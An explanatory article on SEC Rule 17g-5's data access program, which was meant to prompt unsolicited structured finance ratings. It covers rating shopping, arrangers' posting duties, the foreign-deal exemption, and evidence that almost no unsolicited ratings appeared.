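# SEC Rule 17g-5 and the unsolicited structured finance ratings that never came

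## Structured finance, credit ratings and the conflict of interest

Rule 17g-5 is a US regulation on conflicts of interest at credit rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, added a data access program to the rule in December 2009. The program covers structured finance products, which are securities whose payments come from a pool of loans or other assets and which are usually divided into layers of differing risk. When the seller of such a product hires an agency to rate it, rival agencies can obtain the confidential data that the hired agency received. The SEC hoped that the rivals would publish unsolicited ratings, which the seller had neither requested nor paid for, and so expose any rating that the hired agency had set too high. The program has been in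 force since June 2, 2010, but almost no unsolicited ratings have appeared.

The SEC's hope grew out of the way these securities work and the way rating agencies earn their money.

### Pools and layers

Mortgage-backed securities, which were at the center of the financial crisis of 2007–2009, are built in a way typical of structured finance. A trust, a legal shell with no employees, buys a pool of home loans, usually several thousand. It raises the money by selling securities and passes the borrowers' monthly payments on to the investors who buy them. The arranger, which may be the issuer, sponsor or underwriter of the securities, puts the deal together and hires the rating agencies.

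A trust with a pool of $100 million in loans might sell it in three layers, called tranches: a senior layer of $80 million, a middle layer of $12 million and a bottom layer of $8 million. The bottom layer absorbs losses first, then the middle. If defaults cost the pool $5 million, the bottom layer shrinks to $3 million and the others lose nothing. If they cost $15 million, the bottom layer loses its full $8 million, the middle layer loses $7 million and the senior layer loses nothing. The senior layer loses money only when losses exceed $20 million, so it has 20 percent loss protection. Because it is the safest layer, it pays the lowest interest.

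A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) applies the same structure to debt securities instead of loans. Its trust typically holds about 200 securities, and before the crisis many of those were layers of subprime mortgage deals, which pool loans to borrowers with weak credit. The agencies rated a CDO mainly from the ratings of the securities inside it and did not go back to the loans, so mistakes in those ratings carried over into the CDO's ratings.

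### What a rating is and who pays for it

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely an issuer is to default on the interest and principal it owes. Agencies express it as a letter grade, from AAA for the safest debt down to D. Debt rated BBB- or above (Baa3 on some scales) counts as investment grade, and investors call the rest junk. In a structured deal, each layer except the lowest gets its own rating.

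The SEC's *Proposed Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2008) includes an example of how an agency decides whether to rate a layer AAA. The analyst tests the loan pool under a series of stress scenarios. In the harshest, 40 percent of the loans default and the trust recovers half the principal on each, so the pool loses 20 percent. A layer then needs 20 percent loss protection to earn AAA. If the arranger has proposed only 18 percent, the analyst may offer AA. The arranger can accept that, or move 2 percent of the principal out of the senior layer to get AAA. The analyst can also decide that 18 percent is enough, because the company collecting the payments is good or because similar pools have done well. Arrangers generally want the largest senior layer they can get, since it is the cheapest to fund, so the analyst's decision to accept 18 percent can save them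 a good deal of money.

In 1975 the SEC also began using ratings to decide how much capital securities firms must hold against the bonds they own. It called the agencies whose ratings counted "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" (NRSROs), but didn't define the term for decades. Congress created a registration system in 2006, and an NRSRO is now a credit rating agency registered with the SEC. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024), there were ten NRSROs in March 2024, and three of them, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, earned 91 percent of the revenue.

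Credit rating agencies' first customers were investors. John Moody founded the first agency in 1909 to give them information on railroad bonds. In the 1970s the agencies began charging the sellers of securities instead, an arrangement known as the issuer-pay model. Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete* links this change to the photocopier, which let one subscriber pass a rating to many people who had not paid. By early 2009, issuer-paid ratings made up over 98 percent of all current NRSRO ratings, according to the SEC's *Re-Proposed Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2009).

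Having issuers pay for ratings solved the copying problem but created a conflict of interest. The seller wants the highest rating it can get and chooses which agency gives it, while the agency wants the seller's next deal. Agencies also have a reason to protect their reputations, since a seller has little use for a rating that the market will not accept. But that incentive is weaker because the agency is paid within weeks, while the loans behind a bad rating may take years to fail.

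### Why the conflict is sharper than for company bonds

The same agencies also rate company bonds under the issuer-pay model, and those ratings reportedly did not fail in the same way before the crisis. Issuer-pay therefore cannot fully explain the failure of structured finance ratings.

Thousands of companies issue bonds, and few of them matter much to a rating agency's income, but in structured finance a handful of arrangers brought deals repeatedly. SEC staff found only 22 arrangers in a sample of 642 subprime mortgage deals, and 12 of them accounted for 80 percent of the business. The SEC (2009) called the conflict of interest "particularly acute" for this reason when it adopted the Rule 17g-5 program.

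*Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2011) put rating fees at up to $135,000 for a mortgage-backed security and up to $750,000 for a CDO. By the first quarter of 2007, structured finance reportedly supplied 53 percent of Moody's revenue. An agency typically collected its fee only if it issued the rating, so an analyst who held out for more protection risked losing the fee for work already done.

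Arrangers also had more freedom than companies to change what the agency was rating. An arranger can swap loans in and out of the pool or redraw the layers until the agency's model yields the desired grade, while a manufacturer cannot become a different business to improve its rating. Arrangers often told the agency in advance which grade they wanted for each layer.

The last difference matters most for the program. An outside analyst can study a listed company from its published accounts, but to study a mortgage deal the analyst needs the loan tape, a file that lists each loan's size and type, the borrower's credit score, the property's location and the ratio of the loan to the property's value. Agencies used between 40 and 60 such characteristics per loan. Some of the information behind a structured finance rating was generally not public, so an outsider who suspected a rating was too generous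 had no good way to check it.

### Rating shopping and rating inflation

Suppose an arranger shows a $500 million pool to three agencies, and each analyzes it honestly. For a AAA rating, the first would require 8 percent loss protection, the second 10 percent and the third 12 percent. The AAA layer could then be $460 million with the first agency, $450 million with the second or $440 million with the third. The arranger hires the first. If the next layer down pays one percentage point more in interest, that choice saves $200,000 a year compared with hiring the third. Investors see the AAA rating but never learn that the other two agencies would have required more protection, because those agencies were not hired and published nothing.

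This practice of collecting indications from several agencies and hiring the most lenient is called rating shopping. The three requirements in the example average 10 percent, and if the agencies err at random, that average is a better guess than any one of them. The deal nevertheless goes to market at 8 percent. No agency shaded its opinion, so the bias comes entirely from selecting the most lenient one.

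A second rating would help somewhat. An arranger who needed AAA from two agencies would hire the two with the lowest requirements and build to 10 percent. That removes the bias in this example, though investors would still not know that a third agency required 12 percent. With more agencies to choose from, the bias would tend to return. In practice, arrangers used two ratings, and sometimes one.

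In 2009 the economists Skreta and Veldkamp used this mechanism to explain why the upward bias in ratings seemed recent, even though issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s. They argued that the assets had become more complex. The example suggests why complexity would matter. If the three agencies had required 9.9, 10 and 10.1 percent, the arranger would have gained almost nothing by choosing among them. Arrangers benefit from shopping for ratings when honest analysts disagree, and analysts disagree more about assets that are hard to value.

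Rating inflation means giving a higher rating than the agency's own honest analysis supports. The second agency would be inflating its rating if, after losing the deal, it told the next arranger that 8 percent was enough while its analysts still believed in 10. Ratings shopping creates pressure to do this. In a May 2004 S&P e-mail, an exhibit from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the writer complained that "we just lost a huge Mizuho RMBS deal to Moody's" (RMBS are residential mortgage-backed securities) and connected the loss to S&P's rating criteria. The e-mail is good evidence that an agency could lose business because of its standards, but it doesn't establish whether S&P then lowered them.

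The two problems look identical to an investor because both produce a AAA rating on securities with too little protection against losses. The same remedy might address both. If the agency that wanted 12 percent could see the final deal and publish its view, investors would have a reason to doubt the rating whether the hired agency was dishonest or just the most optimistic of the three.

### What the official inquiries found

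The SEC (2008) spent ten months examining Fitch, Moody's and S&P and published its findings that July. None of the three had comprehensive written procedures specific to mortgage securities and CDOs. They did not always manage conflicts of interest properly or record why they had departed from their own models. Surveillance, the monitoring of a rating after the security has been sold, appeared weaker than the work on initial ratings.

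After a two-year investigation, the Senate subcommittee reached a harsher conclusion, that when sound ratings conflicted with profitable fees, the agencies "chose the fees." It cited internal e-mails as evidence that agency staff knew their ratings would not hold and delayed tougher criteria to protect market share. Over 90 percent of the AAA ratings given to mortgage-backed securities in 2006 and 2007 were later downgraded to junk. The independent Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission added that major firms and investors had "blindly relied on credit rating agencies as their arbiters of risk."

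Mass downgrades prove that the ratings were wrong, but not why. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agencies' defenders said that the agencies, like many respected observers, had expected house prices to hold up. The agencies' models also contained little or no data from a period of falling prices. A study by Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2010, found that rating standards, adjusted for the risk of the deals, declined progressively between the start of 2005 and mid-2007. A constant error about house prices would not explain that decline, though growing optimism might. The study also found that deals with many low-documentation loans did worse than their initial ratings implied, although ratings on the whole still held useful information for investors. These findings are about equally consistent with ratings inflation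 and ratings shopping.

### The SEC's argument for outside ratings

The SEC first proposed opening the data in June 2008. It wanted other agencies to be able to rate the same deals, so that investors could compare the results and an agency that had yielded to pressure from an arranger would risk exposure. The first version would have made much of the information public. In its February 2009 re-proposal, the SEC described the original intent as helping academics as well as rating agencies do independent analysis. Most commenters raised legal or practical objections. The version the SEC adopted in December 2009 limits access to NRSROs that sign an annual undertaking.

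Some agencies doubted that outsiders would behave as the SEC hoped. Japan Credit Rating Agency warned that a non-hired agency would have a motive to offer the most favorable rating the data allowed, to take the arranger's business from the agency already hired. Moody's argued that arrangers would start choosing whichever agency demanded the least information. The SEC acknowledged the first danger but gave three reasons to think it manageable. A companion rule would make agencies disclose their rating histories, so investors could see which had been too generous. Agencies paid through investors' subscriptions would have no income from arrangers to protect. And an arranger who had shopped for a high rating might still get lower ones from agencies it had passed over.

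The SEC did not lay its case out step by step, but the case depends on four premises.

1. **Non-hired agencies get the data.** The SEC blamed missing information for the fact that structured finance products frequently carried only one or two ratings, all from hired agencies.
2. **The data suffice.** What the arranger gave the hired agency has to be enough for an outsider to reach a rating it can defend. It also has to arrive early enough, because the SEC wanted investors to have unsolicited ratings before they bought.
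3. **Non-hired agencies choose to publish.** The program creates an opportunity to rate a deal. An agency must still find the work worth its cost when no arranger is paying.
4. **Investors heed the result, or hired agencies fear it.** If investors pay attention, a low outside rating makes an overrated security harder to sell. If hired agencies are afraid of being shown up, they resist the arranger from the start. The second effect could occur even with few unsolicited ratings in print, as long as the hired agency believed that one might appear.

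## What the rule requires of hired agencies and arrangers

Rule 17g-5 bars an NRSRO from issuing or maintaining a rating while it has certain conflicts of interest, unless it discloses the conflict and keeps written procedures for managing it. In 2009 the SEC added another conflict, being paid by an arranger to rate a structured finance product. For that conflict alone, it imposed a further condition in paragraph (a)(3), which set up the program that opened the data.

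The SEC could have banned the issuer-pay model, as the same rule bans some other conflicts, such as rating a client that supplied 10 percent or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous fiscal year. Instead, it left the model legal and tried to subject the ratings to outside scrutiny.

The SEC adopted the program on November 23, 2009. The Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of rules, published it on December 4, so some SEC documents give December as the month of adoption. Agencies and arrangers had 180 days from publication to prepare, until June 2, 2010.

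### Listing the deal

Suppose that in March 2016 a fictional lender, Alder, decides to sell $600 million of securities backed by 2,400 home loans. It hires two fictional agencies, Birch and Cedar, to rate them. A third, Dogwood, rates similar deals but has no part in this one.

Birch must list the deal on a password-protected website, along with every other structured finance product for which it is working on an initial rating. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires each entry to give the type of security, the issuer's name, the date the rating process began and the address of the website where the arranger will post its data. Birch's entry might read "residential mortgage-backed security, Alder Mortgage Trust 2016-1, March 7, 2016," followed by a web address. The entry need not include the size of the deal or the rating Alder hopes for. Cedar lists the same deal on its own site.

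Birch must give free and unlimited access to this list to any NRSRO with a valid certification, the annual undertaking that non-hired agencies file with the SEC. It doesn't have to tell anyone when the list changes. The agency DBRS had suggested that arrangers e-mail the other agencies about new deals. S&P and Moody's opposed any e-mail requirement, and S&P argued that an agency should not have to write to rivals that might have no interest in a deal. The SEC agreed. It required hired agencies to list new deals promptly and only encouraged them to offer e-mail alerts, so Dogwood may still have to check each competitor's site.

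Paragraph (a)(3) doesn't define when a rating process begins, which matters for rating shopping. If Alder shows its pool to five agencies before hiring two, it is debatable whether the other three ever had to list the deal.

### Posting the data

Before Birch and Cedar can rate the deal, Alder must promise each of them in writing that it will run its own password-protected website and admit any NRSRO with a valid certification. Alder must post there everything it gives either agency to determine the initial rating, including information about the loans and the legal structure of the deal. It must post each item "at the same time" as it gives the item to the agency.

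On March 9 Alder sends both agencies the loan tape and posts it on the site. If the tape is a searchable spreadsheet, the SEC expects the posted copy to be one too. Alder may still deliver Birch's copy directly, as long as the posted version doesn't hamper Dogwood's work. In April Alder replaces 80 of the loans and sends a revised tape. It must then mark which tape is current, or Dogwood might rate the old pool.

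Cedar also asks for the borrowers' cash reserves, which Birch never requested, and Alder has to post those figures too. Two industry associations had wanted the hired agency to do all the posting. The SEC preferred that the arranger do it because hired agencies often ask for different information, and an outsider would otherwise have to gather it from several websites.

The SEC also closed a gap in its original draft. Trustees and loan servicers supply much of the data on how a deal is performing, so an arranger might have avoided posting that data by having a contractor send it to the hired agency. After the rating agency Realpoint raised the issue, the SEC extended the arranger's promise to post information to include any information that the arranger "contracts with a third party to provide" to the hired agency.

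Amendments in 2014 added a due diligence form to these requirements. Arrangers often pay outside firms to check loans against the original paperwork. Such a firm must describe the scope of its review and summarize its findings on a form called ABS Due Diligence-15E. The arranger must promise to post any such form promptly after receiving it. The hired agency must publish the form with its rating (SEC, 2019), so investors can read this part of the file too.

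Arrangers worried about Regulation FD, a separate SEC rule that restricts companies from giving important nonpublic information to selected outsiders. The rule already had an exception for rating agencies that published their ratings. The SEC widened it so that arrangers could also share information with agencies that sell their ratings to subscribers. S&P and Moody's objected that these agencies might pass confidential information, or rating decisions based on it, to favored clients. The SEC answered that every NRSRO must already have policies to prevent misuse of such information, and that agencies using the program would also promise to keep it confidential.

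The members of the arranging group also have to decide which of them will post the information. The underwriter, the bank that sells the securities to investors, may send material to the agencies independently of the lender. Ulum and Van Gorp (2010), two lawyers writing for issuers before the program took effect, recommended settling the question by contract. They expected issuers to take on the task, since issuers usually hire the agencies and want to control what they receive. Some issuers had already done something similar under an emergency lending program during the financial crisis, which required them to give the Federal Reserve Bank of New York the same information they gave the rating agencies.

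Dogwood gets the documents but has no right to ask the arranger about them. Realpoint asked the SEC to let subscriber-paid agencies question arrangers. The SEC replied that making arrangers answer would go beyond the rule's intended scope. If a column in the loan tape makes no sense, Birch's analyst can call Alder, while Dogwood's analyst may have to work it out alone.

### Phone calls and meetings

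Birch's call is a problem for Alder because the promise covers information, not just documents. Moody's warned that the program would discourage issuers from speaking freely with analysts. The SEC accepted that exchanges would become more formal but considered this an improvement. With a document, an analyst doesn't have to rely on her memory, and SEC staff who later examine the rating can see what the agency knew.

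The SEC did not specify when a conversation produces information that must be posted. Ulum and Van Gorp told issuers to ask whether they had gone beyond their written submissions or merely explained them. Suppose Birch's analyst asks why 60 loans in one Florida county lack recent appraisals. If Alder's staff direct her to a note already in the file, they have added nothing. But if they tell her that a hurricane delayed the appraisals and damaged 12 of the houses, they should post that information in writing. Issuers must make the same judgment about visits to the agency. Ulum and Van Gorp thought some issuers would post transcripts or recordings of whole meetings to avoid doubt.

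The promise covers only what the arranger gives the agency. If Birch tells Alder that the senior layer needs two more percentage points of loss protection, Alder has no duty to post that reply. Dogwood can compare successive versions of the deal and guess why they changed, but it may not see the negotiation, where an agency might yield to pressure.

### After the first rating

Birch publishes its rating in May, and Alder sells the securities. Birch may then remove the deal from its list, which covers only initial ratings in progress. It could also have removed the deal if Alder had abandoned the rating process.

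Alder has to keep its website up because its promise also covers information for monitoring the rating. Each month the servicer reports how many borrowers have fallen behind on their payments. If Alder sends Birch that report, or has contracted for the servicer to send it, Alder must post it on the site at the same time. Dogwood could therefore rate the deal for the first time in 2018, after seeing two years of payments. But it would need to have kept the web address, which might no longer be on Birch's list.

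The rule sets no date on which Alder may close the site. Ulum and Van Gorp saw little point in maintaining it once the securities had paid off.

### Why the promise goes to the agency

Alder's duties come entirely from its promises to Birch and Cedar, since the program does not order arrangers to do anything. The SEC's legal authority helps explain this indirect design. The SEC adopted the program partly under a statute that lets it prohibit conflicts of interest at NRSROs or require the agencies to manage and disclose them, and it called the design consistent with how it regulates NRSROs.

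Fitch, Moody's and a committee of the American Bar Association objected that agencies would have to police their own clients. The committee proposed that arrangers make their promises to the SEC instead. The SEC still had arrangers make them to the agencies, and replied that an agency needs only a promise on which it can "reasonably rely" and does not have to enforce anything.

Whether reliance is reasonable depends on the circumstances. The SEC said it is less likely to be reasonable if the arranger has broken its promises before, is breaking them now, or has a pattern of failing to correct breaches promptly. Birch can keep relying on Alder's promise if Alder's website goes down for a weekend. But if Alder has posted its loan tapes weeks late on four deals and ignored complaints, Birch probably cannot rely on its promise for a fifth.

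Alder may ask visitors to click "Agree" on a confidentiality notice before they open the files. It may also check that they work for an NRSRO, and Ulum and Van Gorp suggested refusing passwords to anyone with a personal e-mail address. But the hired agency may also no longer be able to rely on the promise if such steps significantly impede other agencies' access or their ability to issue a rating.

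An agency violates the rule if it issues or maintains an arranger-paid rating without a promise on which it can reasonably rely. The program itself sets no penalty for the arranger. The SEC expected arrangers to keep their word because the hired agency could respond to a broken promise by withdrawing the ratings they had paid for and refusing to rate their future deals.

That would be a severe punishment, because structured securities are hard to sell without ratings. But Birch would have to give up a repeat client's fees to benefit a competitor, and withdrawing a rating would also hurt investors who already held the securities. Birch also has little reason to look for a breach, because knowing of one would put it on notice. Dogwood would be more likely to notice a missing file, but Alder made no promise to Dogwood. Dogwood can complain to Birch or to the SEC, which said it would take seriously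 any concerns about arrangers posting data in an inferior format.

### Which deals the program covers

The program applies to any security "issued by an asset pool or as part of any asset-backed securities transaction" when an arranger pays for the rating. The American Bar Association committee found this too broad and suggested using the narrower definition in Regulation AB, the SEC's disclosure rule for asset-backed securities. The SEC refused because it wanted to cover the full range of structured finance, including securities backed by car loans, student loans and credit card debt, as well as synthetic CDOs, which track the performance of other debts without owning them. The program does not cover ordinary company bonds.

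Alder could not avoid the rule by selling its securities privately. Arrangers sell many structured deals only to large institutions, under exemptions from SEC registration such as Rule 144A. Ulum and Van Gorp saw no basis for excluding these private placements, since the rule depends on who pays for the rating, not on who may buy the security. They thought the rule also covers unpublished ratings, known as private or shadow ratings, unless the agency decides that such an opinion is not a rating.

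Chapman and Cutler's *Overview of Rule 17g-5* (2013), a law firm's guide, includes asset-backed commercial paper conduits among the products the rule covers. These conduits issue short-term debt to finance pools of loans or invoices. According to Ulum and Van Gorp, a securitization that sells all its securities to a single conduit is also covered if its arranger pays for a rating after the compliance date.

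The program applies only when an arranger hires an agency for an initial rating on or after June 2, 2010. Ulum and Van Gorp concluded that arrangers did not have to post anything for securities with earlier ratings, even when agencies were still monitoring them, because no one had made the necessary promise. On that reading, the program did not cover the mortgage securities of 2005 to 2007, whose ratings had failed badly.

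### Deals sold outside the United States

The largest agencies rate deals around the world, and the SEC had not made clear whether a foreign arranger selling only to foreign investors would need a website too. In March 2010 Ulum and Van Gorp thought the agencies might apply the program worldwide, much as Fitch and S&P had just done with a European Union requirement to mark structured finance ratings with a special symbol.

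Foreign regulators intervened before that could happen. Officials from Britain, Japan, Germany and Ontario told SEC staff that many arrangers in their markets had not known about the promise and could not be ready by the June 2 compliance date. Without it, agencies could not rate their new deals, and local markets might stop working. Regulators and European issuers also saw possible conflicts with EU data protection and bank secrecy law. On May 19, 2010, the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Conditional Exemption for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2010) excused agencies from the program for wholly foreign deals until December 2.

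The temporary exemption lasted more than nine years. The SEC extended it in November 2010, November 2011 and November 2012 (SEC, 2012), and later extensions carried it to December 2019. In September 2018 the SEC proposed making the exemption permanent. Moody's, an individual commenter and two industry groups writing jointly all supported the proposal, and the permanent exemption took effect on September 13, 2019.

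By 2019 the SEC's reasons for the exemption had changed. In 2010 it had stressed that foreign arrangers were unprepared, which could hardly justify a permanent exemption. It now relied on international comity (the respect one country's authorities show for another's laws) and on its limited interest in securities offered and sold entirely abroad.

The permanent exemption has two conditions. The issuer must not be a "U.S. person," a legal category that the SEC uses in its other rules on foreign offerings. The SEC chose this test in 2010 over one based on location because the issuing trust often has no physical location. The agency must also have a reasonable basis to conclude that all offers and sales by the issuer, sponsor or underwriter will take place outside the United States.

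Suppose a Dutch bank sells mortgage securities through a Dutch trust to insurers in Amsterdam and Paris. If its rating agency asks how the bank plans to market the securities and obtains a written assurance that it will sell them only outside the United States, the program does not apply. If the underwriter also plans to offer the securities to a pension fund in Ohio, the exemption is unavailable. Resales by unconnected investors do not count, so a French insurer that later sold its holding to the pension fund would not by itself bring the deal into the program.

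In a comment on the 2018 proposal, the two industry groups reported that very few non-hired agencies had ever asked to see the arrangers' websites, and called the program ineffective. The SEC directed its staff to evaluate how well the program was working for the deals it still covered.

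## What non-hired agencies published after 2010

By 2019, when the SEC told its staff to evaluate the program, agencies had been able to use it for nine years. By one industry commenter's account, very few had asked to see deal data, and no one could identify an unsolicited rating that had resulted. Agencies did publish commentary, which analyzes a deal or sector without assigning a rating, but the best-documented examples drew on files that anyone could download.

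Access, ratings and commentary should be counted separately because each can occur without the others. Suppose Dogwood, the fictional agency that Alder did not hire, logs in to Alder's website and studies the loan tape but publishes nothing. It has used the program without informing investors. Dogwood could also write about risky home loans using public records, which would give investors information that didn't come from the program. The SEC wanted agencies like Dogwood to open the data and then publish a rating.

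### The search for unsolicited ratings

The broadest evidence on ratings comes from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation in late 2019. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of the article, *SEC Fix for Conflicts of Interest at Credit-Ratings Firms Has Failed*, the SEC declined to answer questions about the program. In response to a public records request, it said it had done a "thorough search" of its records and "did not locate or identify" any unsolicited ratings that agencies had published under the program. A trade association and a committee of bond investors that advises the SEC also knew of little evidence that any existed.

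Moody's, S&P, Fitch and Kroll Bond Rating Agency, a smaller competitor, each told the *Journal* that they had produced no unsolicited ratings under the rule. DBRS and Morningstar, which had recently merged, said only that they had produced none in 2019 and did not expect to produce any in future. Their answer does not cover 2010 to 2018, when the two firms were significant competitors. DBRS alone rated about a fifth of new US asset-backed securities, by value, in 2016.

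These six firms were all but one of the seven agencies the SEC counted as registered to rate asset-backed securities in August 2019. The other, A.M. Best, specializes in insurance companies and rated no new US asset-backed deals in 2016 or the first half of 2017.

The SEC's answer is still not a complete count. Its staff could find only what was in the SEC's own records, and an agency that sold an unsolicited rating to its subscribers might have left little trace there. The answer is also limited to ratings "under the program," so neither the SEC nor the agency would have had to count a rating based on public documents if the agency hadn't opened the arranger's website.

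Even so, these gaps probably leave out few ratings. SEC staff examine every agency at least once a year, as Kane (2020) explained in *The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings and NRSRO Regulation*, a speech she gave as director of that office. They would probably have noticed an agency that regularly rated other agencies' deals. The agencies also had no obvious reason to hide such ratings from a reporter, since a rating few people see can do little to embarrass a competitor.

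Agencies rated 393 new US asset-backed deals in 2016, excluding mortgage deals, and each deal had about two raters. Seven agencies were registered, so there were nearly 2,000 opportunities that year for an agency to rate a deal without being hired. Even if the SEC's search had missed a few dozen unsolicited ratings over the decade, the conclusion would be the same.

### Visits to the arrangers' websites

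Much less is known about how often agencies opened the data. The claim that very few non-hired agencies had requested access came from a single comment letter on the SEC's 2018 proposal. The commenter based it on longstanding discussions among its member firms that issue securities. Issuers are in a good position to know, because agencies have to ask them for passwords. But issuers also pay to run the websites, which gives them a motive to call the program useless. The SEC repeated the claim but gave no number, time period or agency names.

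The claim that "very few" agencies had requested access is also ambiguous, because it doesn't give the number of deals they opened. With seven agencies registered and about two hired for each deal, only about five others were likely to ask for any deal's data. "Very few" of them could mean one or two, and even one agency could open hundreds of deals in a year.

The SEC should have better figures. Rule 17g-5 prescribes the wording of the certification, which requires an agency that has used the program to state how many securities it opened data on in the most recent year and how many of those it rated. An agency that opened data on fewer than ten securities can say that instead. Outsiders cannot add up these numbers, however. In a 2024 cost estimate, *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*, SEC staff confirmed that the SEC does not make certifications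 public and said they did not expect arrangers to do so either.

The certifications nevertheless make the failed records search more informative. Suppose Dogwood opened data on 200 securities in 2016. An agency must promise to rate at least a tenth of the securities whose data it opens if it opens ten or more in a year, so Dogwood would have had to rate 20 of them, and its next certification should report those ratings. If the SEC's search included the certifications, finding no examples suggests that no agency both used the program on that scale and kept its promise. An agency could still have looked at a few securities every year, rated none of them and stayed within the rules.

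In February 2020 Kane asked the public for help with the staff evaluation, including whether the rule was fulfilling its purpose and what changes might make it more effective. She gave no usage figures and noted only that the SEC had received a comment "suggesting that the program is not achieving the Commission's goals." The American Bankruptcy Institute's *SEC Rethinks Approach to Conflicts Among Bond-Rating Firms* reports that the *Journal* treated her remarks as a tacit admission that the program had failed. Kane did not go that far, and she was speaking for herself, not for the SEC.

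No count of visits or unsolicited ratings appears to have been published for 2020 to 2026. The most recent official evidence is the 2024 cost estimate, which covers the program's cost, not its use. In it, SEC staff wrote that the program "facilitates the potential issuance of unsolicited ratings," but cited no actual example. They added that without the program, a non-hired agency might find it difficult or impossible to rate an asset-backed security.

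The SEC staff estimated that listing the deals and posting the data takes agencies and arrangers about 60,000 hours a year and costs about $13 million, with more than nine-tenths of the hours spent updating older deals. They used an average of about 1,480 new US deals a year from 2021 to 2023 and assumed that another 9,250 older deals need monthly updates.

The staff estimated that the certifications would take 12 hours a year in total, or two hours for each of the six agencies then registered to rate asset-backed securities. The staff assumed that every agency would file a certification, so the estimate is not evidence that all six did.

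### What the commentary was about

Agencies were more willing to publish commentary than unsolicited ratings. In a 2013 report to Congress, SEC staff wrote that transparency was increasing because some agencies had issued unsolicited commentary on other agencies' ratings, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Annual Staff Reports on Credit Rating Agencies*. Such commentary comes close to what the SEC had wanted, since investors can learn from it that an agency not hired for the deal disagrees with the one that was. But it is less precise than a rating, because investors can't see the size of the disagreement as they could by comparing an A with a AAA. An agency that publishes commentary also takes on no duty to keep monitoring the security.

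In the SEC's *Annual Report on Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2017), SEC staff wrote that transparency might increase if non-hired agencies published commentary or unsolicited ratings. They described commentary and research from Moody's, DBRS, Kroll and Morningstar but gave no example of an unsolicited rating.

Some outside observers also valued commentary. An opinion column in Financial Advisor, *The Credit Ratings Business May Never Get Fixed*, called Kroll's public comments a "welcome and healthy development" even without an unsolicited rating. Whether commentary served the SEC's purpose for the program depends on who wrote it and what it said about the ratings.

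#### Moody's on subprime auto loans

The best-documented case is a report that Moody's published on May 17, 2017. It compared loans from the two largest issuers of securities backed by subprime auto loans, Santander Consumer USA and AmeriCredit, a unit of General Motors' finance company. Santander's deals had suffered higher losses, and the analysts were looking for possible reasons.

Moody's analysts found that Santander had verified the incomes of just 8 percent of the borrowers in a recent deal, according to American Banker's *Subprime auto giant checked income on just 8% of loans in ABS*. AmeriCredit had verified 64 percent. They wrote that a lack of verification creates "more uncertainty around whether borrowers will be able to afford" their payments, as quoted in CNNMoney's *Big auto lender only checked 8% of applicants' incomes* (2017). Santander's loans were also longer and larger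 relative to the value of the cars. More of them were for used cars, and the borrowers had lower credit scores.

An outsider might find this kind of weakness in a loan tape, but Moody's had rated the same Santander securities as high as Aaa, its equivalent of AAA, in February 2017, according to Wolf Street's *Liar Loans Dog Subprime Auto-Loan-Backed Securities* (2017). The report therefore shows an agency discussing a deal it had rated three months earlier. A pool of risky loans also doesn't prove that its top rating is wrong, since the senior layer may have enough loss protection to deserve Aaa.

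The report did start a public argument about the loans. Santander's chief executive, Jason Kulas, answered that proof of income was only one of many factors the company considered, according to Hoffman's *Santander CEO Counters Claims On Limited Income Verifications*. Amy Martin, S&P's lead analyst for auto securities, confirmed the 8 percent figure at an industry conference. She said that many other subprime lenders verified income on every loan and called the lack of verification a concern. But she found that Santander was adjusting its checks for risk, according to Hoffman's *S&P Confirms Santander's Income Verification Claims, Still Expresses Concern*. Investors could therefore hear about the same weakness from two agencies and the issuer.

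Moody's returned to the subject in September 2019. Santander had verified income on less than 3 percent of the loans in a deal of more than $1 billion that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Subprime Auto Lender Checked Income on Just 3% of Loans in Bond* (2019). The share had been as high as 17 percent in some of its 2017 deals. AmeriCredit's share was about 68 percent. These figures show no sign that the 2017 report pressured Santander to check more incomes.

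#### DBRS, Kroll and Morningstar

The other examples in the SEC staff's 2017 report are further from the program's purpose. DBRS created a monthly report on the loans behind public US auto securities, with totals and loan-level detail, to make pools easier to compare. This helps investors do their own analysis but does not show whether DBRS disagrees with another agency's rating.

Kroll criticized its competitors in a June 2017 paper on bond insurers, which promise to pay investors if a borrower defaults. It argued that a bond insurer's rating should depend mainly on the insurer's ability to pay claims. It said the "overly prescriptive criteria" of other agencies might give too much weight to an insurer's market position and future growth. This was a disagreement about method, but it concerned company ratings, for which the Rule 17g-5 program supplies no data.

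Morningstar's February 2017 paper was about two structured finance products: collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which pool loans to companies, and combination notes, which bundle several layers of a CLO into a single security. In October 2016 Moody's had changed its method for rating combination notes to account for the risk that the CLO would refinance its debt. Morningstar wrote that refinancing did not add significant credit risk to a typical note. The paper did not mention Moody's, although Moody's was rating almost 94 percent of rated CLO deals.

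Here Morningstar, the smaller agency, was less worried than the market leader, which was the opposite of what the SEC had hoped for. Morningstar had just entered the business and had issued its first CLO rating in November 2016. It may well have been right about refinancing, but telling the market that a common worry is overdone is also a good way to attract issuers. Japan Credit Rating Agency had warned the SEC about that incentive before the program began, though its warning was about ratings, not commentary.

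The four examples come from a single year, and SEC staff chose them as illustrations, so they are a poor basis for estimating how much commentary agencies published overall. None shows a non-hired agency using an arranger's confidential data to dispute the rating of a particular deal.

### What agencies did with public loan data

Moody's and DBRS got their auto loan data from public filings. Since November 23, 2016, Regulation AB has required issuers of some asset-backed securities to file information on each asset in the pool in EDGAR, the SEC's public database. The requirement covers securities backed by home mortgages, commercial mortgages, auto loans, auto leases and other debt securities.

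The public files and the program only partly overlap. A private placement can fall under the program, but the loan-level filing requirement applies to public offerings. The requirement also doesn't cover credit card or student loan deals. For a public auto deal, however, a non-hired agency could now study the individual loans without asking the arranger for anything.

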